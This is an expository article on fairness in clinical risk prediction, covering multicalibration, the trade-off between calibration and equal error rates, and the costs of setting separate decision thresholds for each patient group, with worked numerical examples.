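Let p be a patient's predicted risk and y the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). In the cell the algorithm is about to correct, let d be the observed rate minus the mean prediction, so the average of p − y is −d. After the algorithm adds d to each prediction, the mean squared error in the cell is

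average of (p + d − y)² = average of (p − y)² + 2d·(−d) + d² = average of (p − y)² − d²

The correction lowers the mean squared error in the cell by d², which is more than α². If the cell holds at least a share γ of all patients, the error over the whole population falls by at least γα². (If a correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the limit reduces the error further.) The mean squared error starts at 1 or less, so there can be at most 1/(γα²) steps.

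In the example, the error relative to the true risks starts at 16 squared percentage points. It falls to 12 after the first correction and to 10 after the second, even though the second correction made the predictions for women of ethnicity A worse.

The limit is usually far higher than the number of steps needed. With cells of at least 0.5% of patients and a tolerance of one percentage point, it is two million steps. But most of a risk model's squared error comes from the unpredictability of individual outcomes, which no correction removes. If the predictions typically miss the true risks by five percentage points, corrections can reduce the squared error by at most about 0.0025, and the limit drops to 5,000 steps.

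Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define γ as the share of patients in the smallest group rather than the smallest cell. Splitting a group into about 1/α ranges produces much smaller cells, so the size of their finished predictor can grow in proportion to 1/(α⁴γ).

The same argument explains why multicalibration need not make a model less accurate overall, at least by this measure. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes the drawback as added complexity, because the corrected model contains the original plus every correction the algorithm has added. A doctor can work out the Pooled Cohort Equations with a calculator, but can't do the same once several hundred corrections follow them.

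### What a finite sample does to the guarantee

The proof assumes that the true average risk in each cell is known, but a hospital can only estimate it from a sample. In a cell of 100 patients with a true risk of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of three percentage points. An algorithm with a tolerance of one point will often adjust such a cell even when the model's predictions for it are already calibrated. The cell would need about 3,600 patients for one point to equal two standard errors.

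Correcting an error lowers the squared error in the sample even when the error is due to chance, so the algorithm always stops, and the finished model always looks multicalibrated on the patients used to fit it. New patients may get worse predictions than they would have before recalibration.

Ordinary statistical allowances for making many comparisons don't fully solve this, because they assume a list of comparisons fixed in advance. Here each correction moves patients between ranges and so changes which cells the algorithm will check next. Using fresh patients for every step would solve the problem but would take an enormous amount of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead borrow from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one person's record can affect a result. They show that a sample in proportion to

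log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

is then enough. The number of groups hardly matters, since only its logarithm counts, but the tolerance matters a lot. Even with a loose α of ten points and groups of at least 10% of patients, the formula gives ten million times the logarithm, before any constant. This is a sufficient number in the worst case and most real problems should need fewer, but no hospital could rely on the guarantee itself.

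Theorists have since narrowed the gap. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), the smallest sufficient sample size grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is an average error across a group's score ranges. Standard algorithms that find and patch errors need a sample that grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴. Halving the permitted error requires about eight times as much data at best, and at least 16 times as much with the standard algorithms. The first methods to reach the better rate produced predictors with a random element, which would be awkward to explain in a clinic, but a recent method avoids this.

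*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model from scratch. This matters for very rich collections of groups, but a hospital with a list of a few hundred groups can simply check them all.

### A test on a million Israeli patients

The largest clinical test is still an early one, by Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021). In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, they adapted the algorithm and applied it to two established models, the Pooled Cohort Equations and FRAX, which predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis. Their records came from Clalit, an Israeli health fund, and covered 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 1,116,324 for FRAX. They defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity,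 socioeconomic status and immigration history.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 studies, describes the design used by Barda and colleagues. Each group had at least 5,000 patients. Barda and colleagues fitted the corrections to 70% of patients and tested them on the held-out 30%.

The team's conference abstract, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), gives the fullest figures by group. It reports a ratio between predicted and observed risk, which is ideally 1. After an adjustment to the local population, the ratio for all patients was 1.01 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.99 for FRAX, so both models passed the usual check. The table shows how much the ratio still varied between groups. A fifth of the groups had a ratio below the first figure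 in each range, and a fifth had a ratio above the second.

| Model | Before | After | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 | +0.12% |
| FRAX | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 | +0.31% |

Barda and colleagues report that the variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by 94.3% for FRAX. (The abstract gives the same numbers of patients but a FRAX figure of 95.7%, so the two analyses must differ slightly.) Because variance is a squared quantity, these percentages make the improvement sound larger than it is. The standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%, respectively. The improvement is still very large, and overfitting can't explain it because the test patients were new to the algorithm.

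The study shows that, with enough data, the algorithm can remove most of the group errors that a single correction for everyone leaves behind. But the test patients came from the same health fund and period as the others, so the results don't show how the corrections would perform in later years, and Tseng and colleagues note that there was no test at another institution. The study also didn't track what doctors did with the new predictions or whether patients had fewer heart attacks or fractures. A group's average prediction can also be right while its predictions near a treatment threshold are wrong.

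The test also did not include groups smaller than 5,000, which presumably contain some of the patients for whom standard models perform worst. A group of 5,000 is about 0.5% of the patients in the test, but in a hospital with 20,000 patients the same share would be only 100 people.

A later study, *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025), began to address changing populations. It used multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration because it requires only that the average prediction in each group be right. Predictions can therefore be too high for a group's low-risk members and too low for its high-risk members. The researchers corrected their models in one population and tested them in another, simulating a change of place and time in one experiment and migration in the other. On average,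 the corrections cut the groups' mean calibration error by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7% in the new population.

Some of the benefit should last, because predictions that are right in each group remain right when the new population is only a different mixture of the same groups. This fails if risk changes within a group. The drop in variance, which means a standard deviation about 46% lower, is also smaller than in the Israeli study of 2021, but the comparison is loose because the models and tests were different.

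A search through hundreds of groups can also find apparent errors that result from good care. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains that if doctors treat patients because a model predicts they are at high risk, and the treatment works, a sound model will appear to overestimate risk. An automatic correction would then lower the predictions most in the groups that doctors treat best.

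### A tolerance that depends on the risk

A fixed tolerance is too loose where risks are low. Suppose the tolerance α is two percentage points and two groups both have a predicted risk of 3%. The true risk could be 5% in one group and 1% in the other, a fivefold difference, and the model would still pass. At a predicted risk of 40%, the true risks could be 42% and 38%, a difference that hardly matters. Accuracy often matters most at low predicted risks, because many preventive drugs have treatment thresholds below 10%.

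Proportional multicalibration sets the tolerance relative to the risk. In each cell it requires

|observed rate − mean predicted risk| / observed rate ≤ α

With α at 20%, a prediction of 3% is acceptable if the observed rate is between 2.5% and 3.75%, and a prediction of 40% is acceptable if the rate is between about 33% and 50%. If two groups have the same prediction, the higher observed rate can be at most (1 + α)/(1 − α) times the lower, or 1.5 times here, at any level of risk. A doctor can therefore interpret a given prediction in much the same way for every group. Because no rate exceeds 1, a model that meets the proportional requirement also meets the ordinary one at the same α.

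Only the test in step 2 of the algorithm needs to change. The stopping argument still holds if the observed rates are all at least r, because each step then lowers the squared error by at least γα²r².

When error is measured relative to the risk, more data is needed for low-risk patients. At a risk of 3%, a 20% error is 0.6 points, and it takes about 3,200 patients for that to equal two standard errors. At a risk of 40%, the same relative error is 8 points, and about 150 patients are enough. Hospitals tend to have many more low-risk patients than high-risk ones, but perhaps not in every small group.

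### When ordinary training is enough

A correctable error in a group raises the model's squared loss, so training a flexible model to minimise that loss should remove many such errors without further correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* proves a version of this for ideally trained networks. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon observe that the proof doesn't specify which groups a network of a given size will be calibrated for.

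Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration on five tabular, two image and two text datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. To make the comparison fair, they fixed the total amount of data, so any data set aside for multicalibration was unavailable for training the original model. Earlier work had often ignored this reduction in training data.

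Multicalibration did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks on the tabular data, which most resemble the inputs of a clinical risk model. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and could easily overfit. Platt scaling and isotonic regression, fitted to everyone together, sometimes did nearly as well with far less computation. Multicalibration helped more with models that were initially poorly calibrated, and with large image and language models, where data were plentiful.

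These results conflict less with the Israeli study than they first seem to. Hansen and colleagues trained new models on data from the same source as their test data, whereas Barda and colleagues applied existing models with a limited set of predictors to a population the models weren't designed for. Those existing models could not have learned the local pattern of errors, and a general adjustment had already failed to remove it. Multicalibration is probably most useful for a hospital that has bought or inherited a model and has a lot of its own data. A hospital training a flexible model on its own patients should first check whether any errors remain to correct.

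Ordinary training can still leave small groups poorly calibrated. If a group makes up 1% of patients and its predictions are all ten percentage points off, it adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) introduces GRADUATE, a method that fits a model of the time until an event with a calibration constraint for each group. Each constraint has to hold however little the group adds to the total loss, and no separate correction stage is needed.

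Another line of work tries to recalibrate without a list of groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, argue in *MCGrad* that industry has made little use of multicalibration because practitioners struggle to specify groups, the algorithms scale badly, and the corrections can harm other measures of performance. That harm fits the finite-sample problem, since a correction that lowers error in the fitting data can raise it in other data. MCGrad trains a series of models, each of which takes the previous model's prediction as an extra input and can therefore learn where that prediction is wrong for particular kinds of people. Tax and colleagues report that it often improves other measures as well, though they designed it for web-scale systems, not hospital records.

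Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analysed this approach in general terms and found that it needs to sort predictions into ranges only once, at the end. Users therefore avoid a setting they would have to get right at every step of the older algorithm. The approach may not reduce the amount of data required, because the models in the series must be flexible enough to represent the errors, and more flexible models need more patients.

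## Why well-calibrated predictions still give unequal error rates

A hospital can recalibrate a model until its predictions are accurate in every group and still miss a much larger share of events in one group than in another. If risk is distributed differently within the two groups, accurate predictions and a shared threshold will usually produce different sensitivities and false-positive rates. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly when calibration conflicts with equal error rates, but they disagree about whether the remaining gaps are unfair.

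### Two groups, one threshold

Suppose a model gives every patient a predicted risk of either 5% or 20%, and a hospital treats everyone at 10% or above. The model is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 patients, so in each group the event happens to 5% of the patients with the lower prediction and 20% of those with the higher one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% | 800 (40 events) | 400 (20 events) |
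| Patients at 20% | 200 (40 events) | 600 (120 events) |
| Base rate | 8% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 80, or 50% | 120 of 140, or 85.7% |
| False-positive rate | 160 of 920, or 17.4% | 480 of 860, or 55.8% |

The hospital treats patients with the same risk in the same way, whichever group they belong to. The error rates differ because they are averages over each group's patients, and the groups have different mixes of risk. Half of the events in group A occur among low-risk patients, whom the hospital does not treat, compared with one in seven in group B. Group A therefore has a higher rate of missed events, and group B has a higher rate of unnecessary treatment. Recalibration can't remove these differences because the predictions are already well calibrated.

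Error rates can differ even when base rates are the same, because they depend on the whole distribution of risk and not just its average. For example, two other groups might both have a base rate of 10%. In the first, every patient has a risk of 10%, so the hospital treats them all, and sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both 100%. In the second, half the patients have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 15%, so the hospital treats only the higher-risk half, and sensitivity is 75% and the false-positive rate 47%.

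### What the impossibility results say

The theory grew out of a dispute about American criminal courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Critics of the report replied, also correctly, that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

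Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explained how they could be. They set out three conditions for a risk score used on two groups:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.

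"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg et al., 2016) considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

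The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. The group's overall average score is (1 − p)x + py, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. The equation then can't hold in both groups unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example above, x is 7.6% and y is 12.5% in group A, while in group B they are 13.4% and 17.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to human judgement, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. A doctor who estimated risks without a model would face the same conflict.

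This theorem is about average scores and does not involve a threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a companion result for decisions made at one. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the event:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a test has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, its sensitivity and false-positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the PPV is 100% and neither group has false positives. This follows from counting the people in each category, so it holds for any test. In the two-group example, where the PPV is 20% in both groups, giving group B the same 50% sensitivity as group A would still leave it with a false-positive rate of 32.6%, nearly twice group A's. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants whose records Chouldechova analysed,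 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some gap in error rates was inevitable at any threshold where the PPVs matched.

Conversely, if a test has equal error rates in groups with different base rates, a positive result implies a different risk in each group. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in two groups with base rates of 20% and 30%. Half of the people it flags in the first group have the event, compared with about 63% in the second.

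### Looking for a compromise

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) measured errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. They found that a calibrated model can equalise one measure of error across groups, such as the average score of people who have the event or a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. It can equalise two different measures only if its predictions are perfect.

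Equalizing even one error measure across groups while keeping calibration makes some predictions less useful. The method is to pick patients at random from the better-served group and replace their predictions with the group's base rate. The predictions stay calibrated but become less informative, and Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated solution has fewer errors. The worse-served group gains nothing, and some patients in the other group lose a useful prediction at random, which few doctors would find easy to defend.

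Replacing a group's predictions with its base rate can't always equalize the average prediction for patients who have the event. In the two-group example, that average is 12.5% in group A and 17.9% in group B. Replacing every prediction in group B with the group's base rate would lower its average only to 14%, which is still higher than group A's.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. One covered heart disease in 906 adults, whom they divided into middle-aged and older people, counting a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted total of errors was already almost the same in the two groups, so little had to change, unlike in the other two tests. Even so, the two groups could still expect different kinds of error. On the COMPAS data, they could not equalise false positives at all without giving up calibration. They recommend choosing either calibration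 or equal error rates, and looking for better data on the group with more errors.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that the impossibility theorems apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output, either the score or the decision. If the scores must be calibrated but only the decisions need equal error rates, a shared threshold can sometimes satisfy both requirements, even when base rates differ. Paulus and Kent's statement that a well-calibrated model will "never" have the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different base rates is therefore too strong.

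In the two-group example, the hospital can equalise error rates with the least total harm across both groups by pooling high-risk and low-risk patients. In group A, it picks about 242 of the low-risk patients at random and pools them with the 200 high-risk patients. The event rate in this pool is 11.8%, so the hospital gives all 442 patients a prediction of 11.8% and treats them. In group B, it pools about 144 of the high-risk patients with the 400 low-risk patients, gives them all a prediction of 9.0%, and does not treat them.

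Every prediction is still calibrated, and both groups now have a sensitivity of 65% and a false-positive rate of 42%. But 144 patients with a 20% risk are no longer treated, and 242 with a 5% risk now get treatment they probably don't need. At a threshold of 10%, where each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive, net benefit per 1,000 patients falls from 22 to 9 in group A and from 67 to 51 in group B. The PPVs also now differ, at 11.8% in group A and 20% in group B, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

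Reich and Vijaykumar show that calibration and equal error rates can be achieved together only if the predictors are informative enough, and that better predictors make this easier. Their algorithm removed the error-rate gap from COMPAS while keeping calibration. The two goals are therefore sometimes compatible, though achieving both can mean deliberately making some predictions less accurate.

### An experiment with cardiovascular risk

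A team at Stanford University measured the conflict on data from six American cohort studies of the kind used for the Pooled Cohort Equations. The data covered 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins. The researchers divided them into four groups by sex and whether they were Black, and used 80% of the people to train models, 10% for recalibration and 10% for testing.

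They compared three models of ten-year risk. The unconstrained model was an ordinary logistic regression that included race and sex. For the group-recalibrated model, they fitted a separate logistic recalibration of its predictions in each of the four groups. The equalized odds model had a penalty in its training for differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates at 7.5% and 20%, the two statin thresholds then in use. (The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the event whom the model misses, or one minus sensitivity.)

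The main measure was threshold calibration error, which is the threshold minus the actual event rate among patients whose predicted risk is exactly at the threshold. The researchers estimated that event rate from a fitted curve. An error of 0.012 at a 7.5% threshold means that patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 6.3%, so a positive value indicates overestimation. To compare groups, the researchers took the standard deviation of the four groups' errors, called the spread below.

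| | Unconstrained | Group-recalibrated | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold calibration error at 7.5%, everyone | 0.012 | −0.001 | 0.033 |
| Threshold calibration error at 20%, everyone | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.236 |
| Spread of that error across groups at 20% | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

At the 7.5% threshold, group recalibration improved calibration overall and in each of the four groups. But the spread of false-negative rates across the groups rose from 0.020 to 0.038, as might be expected from the theory. The increase is less than two percentage points and has no confidence interval, so it is better evidence that calibration and equal error rates can conflict in practice than of how large the conflict is.

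At 20%, recalibration improved the overall figure but made calibration more unequal across groups. For Black men, the error went from 0.033, an overestimate of risk, to −0.071, a larger underestimate. The researchers suggest that the recalibration sample was too small. It had about 2,560 people for four separate corrections, and few of them had predicted risks near 20%. The confidence interval for Black men after recalibration ran from −0.196 to 0.008, so the size of the error is very uncertain. The unconstrained model was also already fairly even across groups, so recalibration had little to correct and could easily add noise.

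The equalized odds model brought error rates closer together across groups. At the 7.5% treatment threshold, the spread of false-positive rates fell from 0.094 to 0.054, and the AUC hardly changed (0.822 against 0.827). But the treatment guideline relies on predicted risk matching actual risk, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% under this model had an actual risk of about 44%. A doctor following the guideline would therefore have held back the most intensive treatment until a patient's risk was more than double the intended level. The researchers concluded that models used with this guideline should prioritize calibration at the treatment thresholds.

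Good overall calibration can also hide group errors at a threshold. At the 7.5% threshold, an earlier revision of the Pooled Cohort Equations had an overall error of 0.000 but a spread of 0.018 across groups, while the unconstrained model had an overall error of 0.012 and a spread of 0.004.

### Whether an error-rate gap is unfair

Many researchers think that gaps in error rates are poor evidence of unfairness. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give a medical example, using data on 18,000 adults from a national American health survey. They modelled diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, and assumed that screening is worthwhile at a risk of 1.5% or more. Under that rule, a hospital would fail to screen 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. This is because white patients with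 diabetes are more likely to have a low predicted risk. Equalising the two rates by moving the thresholds would mean screening some white patients who can expect to be worse off for it and not screening some Asian patients who can expect to benefit.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the philosophical argument that people are owed an appropriate decision threshold, one that strikes the same balance of harms and benefits for everyone. On this view, poor calibration is unfair because it has the same effect as setting a different threshold for one group. Unequal false-positive rates, however, don't show that anyone faced the wrong threshold.

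A group's error rates can also change when its mix of patients changes. If 600 people with almost no risk joined group A, its false-positive rate would fall from 17.4% to 10.5%, even though the hospital would treat every existing patient as before.

A better model would not necessarily remove the gap either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examined ideal models, which have unlimited data and make the best possible use of their predictors, under six ways in which groups can differ. An ideal model was guaranteed to have equal error rates in only one of the six, where a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and only if the model did not know patients' groups. Such a model would not be calibrated within each group.

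Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting patients so that the groups have the same distribution of some characteristic, such as predicted risk, before comparing them. In the two-group example, weighting group A's patients to match group B's mix of scores raises group A's sensitivity from 50% to 85.7%, so the whole gap comes from the difference in risk. However, a model that fits one group badly, perhaps because the training data included too few of its members, can still pass this check.

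Researchers on the other side start from what happens to the patient. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines bias as a difference in performance between groups, and stresses that patients whom a model wrongly labels healthy go untreated when they most need treatment. Chakradeo and colleagues make a similar point about prevention. People whose future diabetes a model misses do not get preventive care, so a group with more missed cases may get less than its share of tests and treatment. In group A, a patient who will have the event has a 50% chance of treatment, compared with 86% in group B, even though the predictions are calibrated.

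The usual reply is that nobody can identify in advance the 40 patients whom the hospital misses in group A. Treating them would mean treating all 800 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, including 760 who would never have the event. That is 19 unnecessary treatments for each useful one, when the threshold allows at most nine.

This reply is convincing only if the predictions are as good as they could be. A group's distribution of predicted risk depends partly on which facts the model uses. Suppose a further test could divide the 800 low-risk patients in group A into 100 with a risk of 26% and 700 with a risk of 2%. The original predictions were perfectly calibrated, but with the test, the hospital would treat 66 of the group's 80 events instead of 40, and sensitivity would rise from 50% to 82.5%. The gap in sensitivity was a sign that the model used too little information about group A,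 which calibration could not reveal. *Fairness in machine learning* allows for this, since it holds that a calibrated process can still be unfair if it is unjustifiably inaccurate.

An error-rate gap is a good reason to look for missing predictors or poor data, but it doesn't prove that either exists. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the rate at which a model wrongly labelled X-rays as having no abnormality differed by about 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Those groups differ greatly in how often they are ill and which illnesses they have, so some gap would be likely even with an excellent model. The figure alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gap better data would remove.

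Fairness also depends on the decision that a prediction supports. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions in which doctor and patient both want an accurate estimate from those in which the patient would always prefer a higher or a lower one. Prescribing statins belongs to the first kind, because a patient gains nothing from an inflated risk and an unnecessary drug. The second kind includes rationed care, such as organ transplants or intensive-care beds, and coercive measures, such as involuntary commitment. In these decisions people have competing claims, and Paulus and Kent think that concerns about fairness between groups apply. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) uses moral analysis to reach a compatible conclusion, that unequal calibration may be unfair in one case and acceptable in another. An example in which one criterion seems right therefore does not establish it for every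 use.

The first side's argument is weakest for rationed care, because a hospital can no longer treat everyone above the threshold. Even there, equalising error rates means missing more patients who will have the event, and the hospital can estimate how many. If the treatment in the two-group example were a programme with 800 places, moving 100 places from patients at 20% risk in group B to patients at 5% risk in group A would reach five more people in group A who will have the event, and 20 fewer in group B.

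## Separate decision thresholds for each group and what they cost

A hospital can leave a model's predictions alone and give each group its own decision threshold. If the model underestimates risk in one group, a lower threshold for that group corrects the error just as group recalibration would. If the predictions are accurate, separate thresholds can equalise error rates only by treating patients with the same risk differently. This usually makes at least one group worse off.

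### Where the best threshold comes from

The best threshold depends on how much treatment helps patients who would have the event and how much it harms those who would not. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient of the first kind and H the harm of treating a patient of the second kind. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected gain from treatment is

pB − (1 − p)H

This is zero when p/(1 − p) = H/B, so the best threshold is

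t = H/(B + H)

Treatment does more good than harm only when the patient's risk exceeds t. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) repeats an example from earlier work on colorectal cancer. Missing a cancer scores −100. Finding one scores −11, because early detection lowers the chance of death but the procedure can injure the colon. Investigating a healthy patient scores −1, and leaving a healthy patient alone scores 0. B is therefore 89 and H is 1, so t is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

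Few hospitals could defend four numbers like these, so analysts usually work backwards from a threshold that doctors already accept. A threshold of 5% implies that the benefit is 19 times the harm, and one of 10% implies nine times. Net benefit uses this ratio to put true and false positives on a single scale:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of patients. A net benefit of 20 per 1,000 is equivalent to finding 20 patients per 1,000 who would have the event, with no false alarms. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. A model with a net benefit below zero, or below that of treating everyone, does more harm than having no model.

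In the two-group example, each group has 1,000 patients, each with a risk of either 5% or 20%, and the hospital treats those at 20%. In group A, it treats 40 patients who would have the event and 160 who would not, so net benefit is 40 − 160/9, or about 22 per 1,000. Treating everyone in group A would give a net benefit of −22. In group B, net benefit is 67 with the model and 44 if everyone is treated. The model is useful in both groups, and its net benefit is higher in group B partly because more patients there are at high risk.

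### Why accurate predictions need only one threshold

The formula for t does not include the patient's group. If a model is calibrated within each group, a prediction of 12% means a 12% risk in every group. If B and H are also the same in every group, the same threshold maximizes net benefit in each.

A different threshold is justified when the treatment's benefits or harms differ between groups. If side effects were twice as harmful in one group, a 10% threshold would rise to 2/11, or about 18%, for that group. A hospital would need evidence about the treatment to justify this change, and a difference in the model's sensitivity doesn't provide it. Individual patients may also weigh the benefits and harms differently, which is a reason to discuss the threshold with each patient rather than infer it from the patient's group.

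### Moving the threshold instead of the predictions

When predictions are wrong for a group, the best cut-off is the raw score at which the group's actual risk equals t. With logistic recalibration, where the corrected logit is a_g + b_g·logit(p_old), a patient's corrected risk reaches t when

logit(p_old) ≥ (logit(t) − a_g)/b_g

A hospital can reach the same treatment decisions by recalibrating a group's predictions or by changing the group's threshold, provided that the recalibration slope b_g is positive. Suppose a group needs a shift of 0.5 on the logit scale and no change in slope. A corrected risk of 7.5% has a logit of −2.51. Subtracting 0.5 gives −3.01, which corresponds to a raw score of about 4.7%. The hospital can raise the group's predictions and treat at 7.5%, or leave them unchanged and treat at 4.7%. It treats the same patients either way, so sensitivity, the false-positive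 rate and net benefit are the same.

Changing a group's threshold is equivalent to recalibrating for only one decision at a time. With the same shift, corrected thresholds of 3% and 20% correspond to raw scores of about 1.8% and 13.2%, so a hospital with several treatment thresholds would have to move each one by a different amount. Recalibration works for all of them at once and gives the doctor an accurate number to discuss with the patient. Without it, a patient with a raw score of 4.7% might hear that their risk is 4.7% and then wonder why the doctor is recommending a drug meant for people at 7.5%.

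A hospital can move the threshold even when it can't change the model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of medication for opioid use disorder, suggests doing so when, for example, an outside vendor supplied the model.

If the hospital neither recalibrates the scores nor lowers the threshold for the group above, some patients miss treatment that would help them. Patients in this group with raw scores between 4.7% and 7.5% have actual risks between 7.5% and about 11.8%. Treating 1,000 of them with an actual risk of 10% would yield about 27 net true positives, and the hospital loses all of these if it applies the 7.5% threshold to the raw scores.

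When a hospital suspects that its predictions for a group are wrong but doesn't know in which direction, Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, a patient has a predicted risk of 4% and the best threshold is 5%. A missed event is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, so they argue for hedging by treating the patient.

The strength of this argument depends on how large the error could be. If the prediction could be off by two percentage points, the patient's actual risk is between 2% and 6%, and the possible loss from treatment is greater than the possible gain. If it could be off by eight points, the risk is between 0% and 12%. Because risk can't fall below zero, the upper limit is then further from the threshold than the lower limit, and treatment becomes the safer choice. Errors of that size are plausible in small groups, so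 a hospital may have some reason to use a lower threshold for patients about whom it has little data. Rothblum and Yona tested their method on predictions of adverse events after traumatic brain injury and found realistic cases in which the more cautious threshold improved net benefit.

### Thresholds chosen to equalise error rates

Researchers in algorithmic fairness often use separate thresholds for a different purpose, which is to equalise error rates. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced the standard method, equalized-odds post-processing, in 2016. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for the best threshold for each group.

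The method begins with the combinations of sensitivity and false-positive rate that each group can reach. If some pair of thresholds gives two groups the same combination, the hospital can use those thresholds. Otherwise it has to make some decisions at random, such as treating everyone with a predicted risk above 15% and half of those between 10% and 15%. This produces error rates between those of the two thresholds, so both groups can have the same combination when neither could reach it with a single threshold. Among the combinations both groups can reach, the method picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

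Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because the hospital only has to match sensitivity between the groups. The table shows what each approach would do in the two-group example. Each cell gives the figure for group A first, then group B.

| Policy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 10% | 50% / 86% | 17% / 56% | 22 / 67 |
| Raise A's sensitivity to match B's | 86% / 86% | 76% / 56% | −10 / 67 |
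| Lower B's sensitivity to match A's | 50% / 50% | 17% / 33% | 22 / 39 |
| Equalized odds | 65% / 65% | 42% / 42% | 9 / 51 |

To raise group A's sensitivity to 85.7%, the hospital must treat about 571 more patients, all at 5% risk. About 29 of them would have the event and 543 would not. At this threshold nine false positives cancel out one true positive, so the change lowers group A's net benefit by about 32 true positives per 1,000. That net benefit is now below zero, so group A, which the policy was meant to help, would be better off if the hospital stopped using the model and treated none of its patients.

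Lowering group B's sensitivity to 50% means withholding treatment from 250 patients at 20% risk, of whom 50 would have the event. The hospital avoids 200 unnecessary treatments, a benefit equivalent to about 22 true positives, so group B has a net loss equivalent to about 28 true positives per 1,000 patients. No one in group A benefits. False-positive rates still differ between the groups under both policies, and raising group A's sensitivity reverses the gap.

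With groups of equal size, lowering group B's sensitivity equalises sensitivity with the smallest total loss. A computer program designed to equalise sensitivity this way would therefore withhold treatment from high-risk patients. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that, in practice, strict equality often makes a model worse for the better-served group without improving it for the other.

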